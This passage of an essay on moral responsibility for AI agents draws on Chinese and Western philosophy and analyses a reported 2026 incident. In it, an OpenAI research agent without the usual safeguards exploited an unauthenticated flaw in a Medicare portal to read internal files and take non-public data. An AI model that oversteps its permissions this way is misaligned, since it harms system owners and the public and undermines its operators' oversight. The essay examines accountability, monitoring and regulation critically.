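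Zhang Xinqing (2011) draws a moderate conclusion from such risks in *合成生命的倫理觀* ("The Ethics of Synthetic Life"). Zhang thinks resisting the technology altogether would be "ethically wrong and practically unwise", given its possible benefits, but uses Daoist ideas about the natural and the artificial to argue that scientists should hold back from some work. Zhang also wants outside supervision, with a system of scientific and ethical review for China. Ray had shown this kind of self-restraint by using a virtual computer, and Li had already called for rules in the 2003 survey.

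Li's study of Hwang Woo-suk shows why Zhang is right that self-restraint is not enough. In 2004, Hwang announced that his team had cloned human embryos and obtained stem cells from one. The work needed many human eggs, and in November 2005 he admitted concealing that some had come from junior members of his team. The head of a hospital had also paid for 20 of the eggs.

Li Zhenzhen and Zeng Jiayan (2012), in *从黄禹锡事件谈科技伦理教育* ("On Ethical Education in Science and Technology from the Hwang Woo-suk Case"), use Li's record of how South Koreans responded to the case. Hwang's fan club gained more than 7,000 members on the day of the admission. In a newspaper poll of 946 people, 68.5% said they would still support him even if he had used an assistant's eggs. The government promised more money.

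The title of Li's 2006 paper is about the importance of ethics to science, and the Chinese title of his 2013 book, *Companion with Goodness*, means roughly "walking with the good". Both titles suggest that he wants ethics to accompany research rather than follow it. But Hwang's own college in South Korea already had an ethics committee. On the day he confessed, the committee announced that he had broken no law or ethical rule, and attributed the criticism to cultural differences between East and West. A review system like the one Zhang proposes would need members who do not share in the scientist's success.

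## Whether an artificial agent can be responsible

Responsibility for a machine's harmful act depends largely on how the machine came to act that way. Li wrote two essays for *Twenty-First Century* that bear on this. "The New Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence" (August 2003) describes robots that work without a central program to plan their behaviour. *現代科學中的非中心化思維* ("Decentralised Thinking in Modern Science", April 2004) is about birds, termites and ants. Li doesn't discuss blame in either essay, but in these systems no single part decides what the whole will do, so it isn't obvious whom to blame when one of them causes harm.

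### Order without anyone in charge

Older robots sensed their surroundings, built a model of them, made a plan and then acted. Li reports that Rodney Brooks of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found this slow and clumsy in a changing world, and removed the modelling and planning steps. His robots consist of layers that link sensing directly to acting. Allen, the first, had one layer for avoiding obstacles, one for wandering at random and one for heading towards distant places. The layers run at the same time, and one can override another.

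Genghis, a later robot, had six legs and looked like a cockroach. Each leg followed a few simple rules. Once Genghis could walk, Brooks's team added sensors and layers without changing the old ones. It could then manage slopes and climb over telephone directories, although nobody had given it instructions for either. Li concludes that its seemingly intelligent behaviour emerged from activities that were not themselves intelligent.

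Li is more careful about human intelligence. Marvin Minsky, who founded the MIT laboratory where Brooks worked, called Brooks's robots useless because Brooks would not give them the traditional programs that handle abstract categories such as time and physical objects. Brooks answered that experience would show who was right. Li agrees that it is too early to judge, though he thinks Brooks had already achieved more in robotics than traditional AI had. Neither side was quite right about what came next, since today's leading AI agents learn most of their behaviour from data but also make elaborate plans.

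Minsky's complaint may matter more for responsibility than for intelligence. A robot with no concept of objects has no concept of property either, so Genghis could walk onto someone's property without being able to know that it was trespassing.

In the 2004 essay, Li argues that people are too quick to assume that order needs a leader. Biologists used to think that slime mould cells gathered into a clump because special "founder" cells caused the others to gather. Evelyn Keller and Lee Segel showed in 1970 that the cells could gather without founders, but many researchers went on believing in founder cells until further work in the 1980s. Simulated termites can likewise heap their dead into one pile by following two rules: pick up a dead termite when they meet one, and put it down when they meet another. If the bird at the front of a flock drops out, the flock carries on, because that bird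 was only at the front by chance.

Li counts this robustness as an advantage, since a few faulty members don't stop the whole system from working. But it also makes blame harder to assign. If a flock flew into an aircraft engine and would have done so even if any one bird had been missing, no single bird's presence made a difference to whether it happened.

Lacking a central controller doesn't rule out responsibility. Li compares the human brain to a parallel computer that handles many senses at once, and no one has found a cell in it that makes our decisions, yet we still hold people responsible. We blame a person for what the whole person does, so with a machine we should ask what the whole machine can do. Where the machine can't be responsible, somebody still chose its rules and where to deploy it.

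### What responsibility requires

Philosophers usually say that people are responsible for an act only if they controlled it and understood what they were doing. A driver whose brakes fail without warning lacks control, and a nurse who injects poison from a bottle someone else labelled as medicine doesn't know what they are injecting. Many philosophers add that a responsible being must be able to answer for the act by giving reasons, disputing or accepting the blame, and behaving differently afterwards. A toddler who pulls a cat's tail can't do much of this yet.

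Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders set a lower bar for moral agency in "On the Morality of Artificial Agents" (2004). They ask for three things:

- Interactivity: the agent and its surroundings act on each other.
- Autonomy: the agent can change its own state without something outside prompting it.
- Adaptability: its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

Anything that passes this test and can do good or harm is a moral agent, even if it has no mind. Genghis would probably fail the test on adaptability, because its rules stayed the same until an engineer added a layer.

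Kenneth Einar Himma's "Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency" (2009) sets a higher standard for moral agency. Himma argues that a moral agent must be able to choose freely and know right from wrong, and that both require consciousness. He also thinks there is no point in punishing something that cannot experience the punishment.

Floridi and Sanders disagree with Himma less than it seems. They distinguish accountability, which means being the source of a harm, from responsibility for it. A rescue dog can be the source of a good act without understanding duty. When an artificial agent does harm, the remedy is to modify, disconnect or delete it. Himma could accept all of this and call the machine merely dangerous, as a bridge can be.

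Chinese philosophers divide in a similar way. *中国国内のAI倫理研究の現状について* (Hou Naizhen, 2022), a Japanese-language survey, covers their work from 2017 to 2021. Liu Yongan treats consciousness as the deciding criterion and holds that AI lacks both a first-person point of view and empathy. Wu Tongli argues, by contrast, that a system which judges situations for itself and adjusts its rules to fit them has real autonomy, and that we should recognise it as a moral subject (道德主体, a common Chinese term for a moral agent). Duan Weiwen calls today's AI a "pseudo-subject" because it imitates the functions of a subject without having a will or self-awareness.

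Dai Yibin (2025), writing in the Shanghai newspaper *Xinmin Evening News*, also makes having a mind a condition of responsibility. Dai argues that a machine cannot leave the system it belongs to. A driverless car may choose its route, but it can't decide to write a paper instead. This argument is weaker now that a single AI model can write papers, repair software and navigate websites. Dai's other main argument, which comes from the philosopher John Searle, is that handling symbols by rule is not the same as understanding them. This objection applies however many abilities a machine has.

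This dispute is unlikely to end soon, since it depends on which systems are conscious, but courts and governments can still decide who should answer for a harm.

### A break-in nobody ordered

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the responsibility gap in 2004. We normally blame the maker or user of a machine because that person could predict and control what it would do. A machine that learns may behave in ways that neither of them could foresee, so it seems unfair to blame them and pointless to blame the machine. Physical robots raise the same problem. Cheng and Zhang (2025), in *The Mechanism of Responsibility Generation and the Logic of Ethical Governance*, refuse to solve it by equating a robot's ability to act with moral personhood.

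But people can be to blame for releasing something they can't predict. Someone who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground can't excuse themselves by saying that nobody could have known which child it would bite. A responsibility gap remains only where the risk was worth taking and everyone took reasonable care.

A break-in in Australia in June 2026 is a good test case. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then tried a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and found that it could send commands to the server through the public reporting page without a password. It read internal files, created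 a small test file and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

OpenAI's security team discovered this only in August, while reviewing billions of test and training runs. It emailed the government agency that runs the portal on 10 September, through an inbox for public tips, and the agency took almost 36 hours to notice. Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, counts 54 days from the break-in to its discovery, and then another 30.

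The break-in and the delay should be considered separately. The delay after August leaves no responsibility gap, because by then people at OpenAI knew what had happened and could have told the government sooner. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) quotes the company's apology, in which OpenAI admits that it should have handled its response better.

The break-in is harder to judge because nobody seems to have intended it, and ABC News reported that it was unclear whether it broke any Australian law. But OpenAI chose to run the agent without the usual safeguards and with access to other people's websites. If OpenAI could reasonably have watched the agent more closely, its failure to do so looks like the neglect of duty that Xia and Li describe in their 2020 paper on medical AI.

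If it could not, Xia and Li would have to treat the break-in as bad luck that the participants should bear together. That may be fair in a hospital, where doctors and patients can both benefit from the diagnostic system. It seems unfair here, because the Australian government never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test.

### Whose responsibility?

Li Jianhua, the Wuhan philosopher, gives the simplest answer, which is that human beings bear full responsibility for AI, not just a share of it, because robots lack self-awareness and cannot explain what they do. The second reason needs updating because AI agents now readily produce explanations, though these may not be the true ones. The conclusion still fits the Medicare case quite well, but it doesn't specify which human beings are responsible, or for how much.

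Duan Weiwen's distinction between responsibility for designing an agent and responsibility for controlling it is useful here. OpenAI both designed and controlled the agent, so this case is easier than most. If a bank had rented the agent and given it the same task, the bank and OpenAI could have blamed each other.

*人工智能体能否成为道德主体?* (2026) ("Can an AI Agent Be a Moral Subject?") draws on Marx to reach a similar conclusion. It argues that people become moral subjects through the practical work of changing the world, in which they learn to set aims and take responsibility. AI, it argues, lacks this practical freedom because algorithms and data determine what it does. That is a weak reason by itself, since human actions have causes too. The paper makes a better political argument that treating AI as a moral subject may hide the people who really hold power over it. News reports called the Medicare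 agent "rogue", which suggests that it disobeyed its operators and draws attention away from the decision to run it without the usual safeguards.

Some psychological evidence supports this worry. Hu Xiaoyong and colleagues (2024) report in *人工智能决策的道德缺失效应及其机制* that people judge immoral decisions less harshly when an AI makes them, feel less outrage and want less punishment. People react more strongly when the AI seems more human. Li (2003) reports Brooks's observation that people start treating a robot as a person at the slightest humanlike signal. A company could therefore shift some of the blame onto its product by making it seem more human, even though this would not make the product any more responsible.

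Cheng Haidong, Hu Xiaocong and Chen Fan (2024) would distribute responsibility among people and machines. In *分布式道德机制* ("Distributed Moral Mechanism"), they object that the usual ways of building morality into AI treat each machine as if it could carry out external rules alone. They would rather let norms develop as people and machines interact. This is the closest of the Chinese positions to Li's decentralised thinking, although the connection is an inference that Li does not make.

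It is a good way to investigate the breach, because it covers the flaw in the portal and the unread email as well as the agent. It works less well for deciding who should make amends. Suppose an inquiry gave the agent 30% of the responsibility. The agent has no money and, as far as anyone knows, would lose nothing it cares about, so either people would have to take on its share or nobody would. Ye Liangfang, a law professor at Zhejiang University, similarly argues in *人工智能是适格的刑事责任主体吗？* ("Is AI a Qualified Subject of Criminal Responsibility?") that AI can't be a proper object of punishment because it can't feel the pain of being punished.

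In *基于道德调节机制的人工智能责任伦理何以可能*, Luo Ao and Li Tao (2026) describe AI as moving through three stages. It starts as a tool, for which people are wholly responsible, then becomes a partner that shares responsibility, and finally a "quasi-subject". Their example of the last stage is the system that adjusts Hangzhou's traffic lights to the flow of cars. The example is unpersuasive because a system can adapt well to traffic without understanding that a delayed ambulance matters. Luo and Li Tao accept, however, that current AI is still essentially different from a real moral subject.

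Their main argument does not depend on the third stage. Following the Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek, they say that AI matters morally because it comes between people and the world, making some things more noticeable and some actions easier. A driver who relies on driving assistance for long enough becomes less alert, even though the law still requires full attention. This explains such accidents well but fits the Medicare breach badly, because no person was deciding to break in and so the agent had no such decision to influence.

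Sun Kaiqi and Wang Jue go further in *逆向价值对齐困境下人工智能治理范式重构* and want people and AI to be two subjects in balance. It is hard to see what that would have changed in Canberra. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and complaining to the agent instead would have achieved nothing.

*论人工生命的生成原则与道德认知能力* (Wei Yidong and Li Yuhui, 2026) proposes developing moral agents from artificial life in two steps. Artefacts would first be made into self-organising systems that show emergence, and these would then develop into agents with bodies and a capacity for moral cognition. This resembles the bottom-up approach of Li Jianhui's early essays. But Tierra had plenty of emergence and nothing like morality, so most of the difficulty lies in the second step. AI has also taken another route, with language models that can discuss right and wrong at length without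 a body or anything like a metabolism. If that counts as moral cognition, it did not need artificial life. If it doesn't, Wei and Li Yuhui need to explain what a body would add. Either way, a responsible agent would have to be able to act on a rule as well as recognise it.

### Rules for makers

Li's own practical advice, in the 2003 survey and the 2020 paper with Xia, is brief. The two essays on decentralised systems contain no explicit recommendations, but they suggest that if harmful behaviour comes from the rules that many parts follow, somebody has to change the rules, because removing one part will not stop it.

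A better rule may be the one in JeeLoo Liu's "Confucian Robotic Ethics" (2017), which Hou's survey summarises. Liu would have a robot put loyalty first, which means doing its assigned job and not going beyond it. An agent assigned to find spending figures would then stop at a page it had no permission to open. Fang Xudong objects that such a robot would be morally indifferent. Mencius thought anyone would be moved to save a child about to fall into a well, but Liu's robot might walk past if rescue was not its job. That would be a serious fault in a robot that looks after children, though too much initiative seems the greater danger in a research agent with internet access.

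China has had general rules on ethics review in science since 2023. In 2025 the industry ministry and other departments published a draft on AI, which Zhu Yue of Tongji University describes in *Xinmin Evening News*. The draft makes universities, hospitals, companies and research institutes responsible for the ethics of their own AI work, and says that those with the means should set up a committee that includes experts in ethics and law. Reviewers would check, among other things, that records allow investigators to trace a problem to a particular stage and person. Highly autonomous decision systems would need a second review by outside experts if they posed risks to safety or health.

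These rules might not have prevented the Medicare breach. OpenAI had records, but nobody looked at the relevant ones for nearly two months. And an agent collecting figures on medical spending may not have seemed risky enough for a second review.

Yang Qingfeng and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University propose intervening while the agent is running. In *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*, a report on artificial superintelligence, they recommend "intelligent contracts" between people and machines. Software would check for ethical conflicts, suspend any it found and pass them to people for a final decision. It would use a four-valued logic, which in its standard form lets a statement be true, false, both or neither, so the system would not have to choose between true and false.

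"Contract" is too strong a word for this, because a party to a contract must be able to keep or break a promise. The pause would be useful without the contract. It could have stopped the Medicare agent when the agent found the flaw in the server, if the software had recognised a conflict. But if a company runs billions of tests, people can review only a tiny fraction, so the safeguard depends almost entirely on what the software flags.

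Australia's plans focus on companies instead. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) lists a safety regulator that could impose penalties, and a possible "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose model causes harm that reasonable steps would have prevented. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Such an offence would close much of the responsibility gap without any finding about the machine's mind. Courts would still have to decide which steps are reasonable for systems that even their makers find hard to predict.

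The Australian government also intends to make companies report misbehaviour by their AI. According to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they would welcome a duty to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that reporting was voluntary for now.
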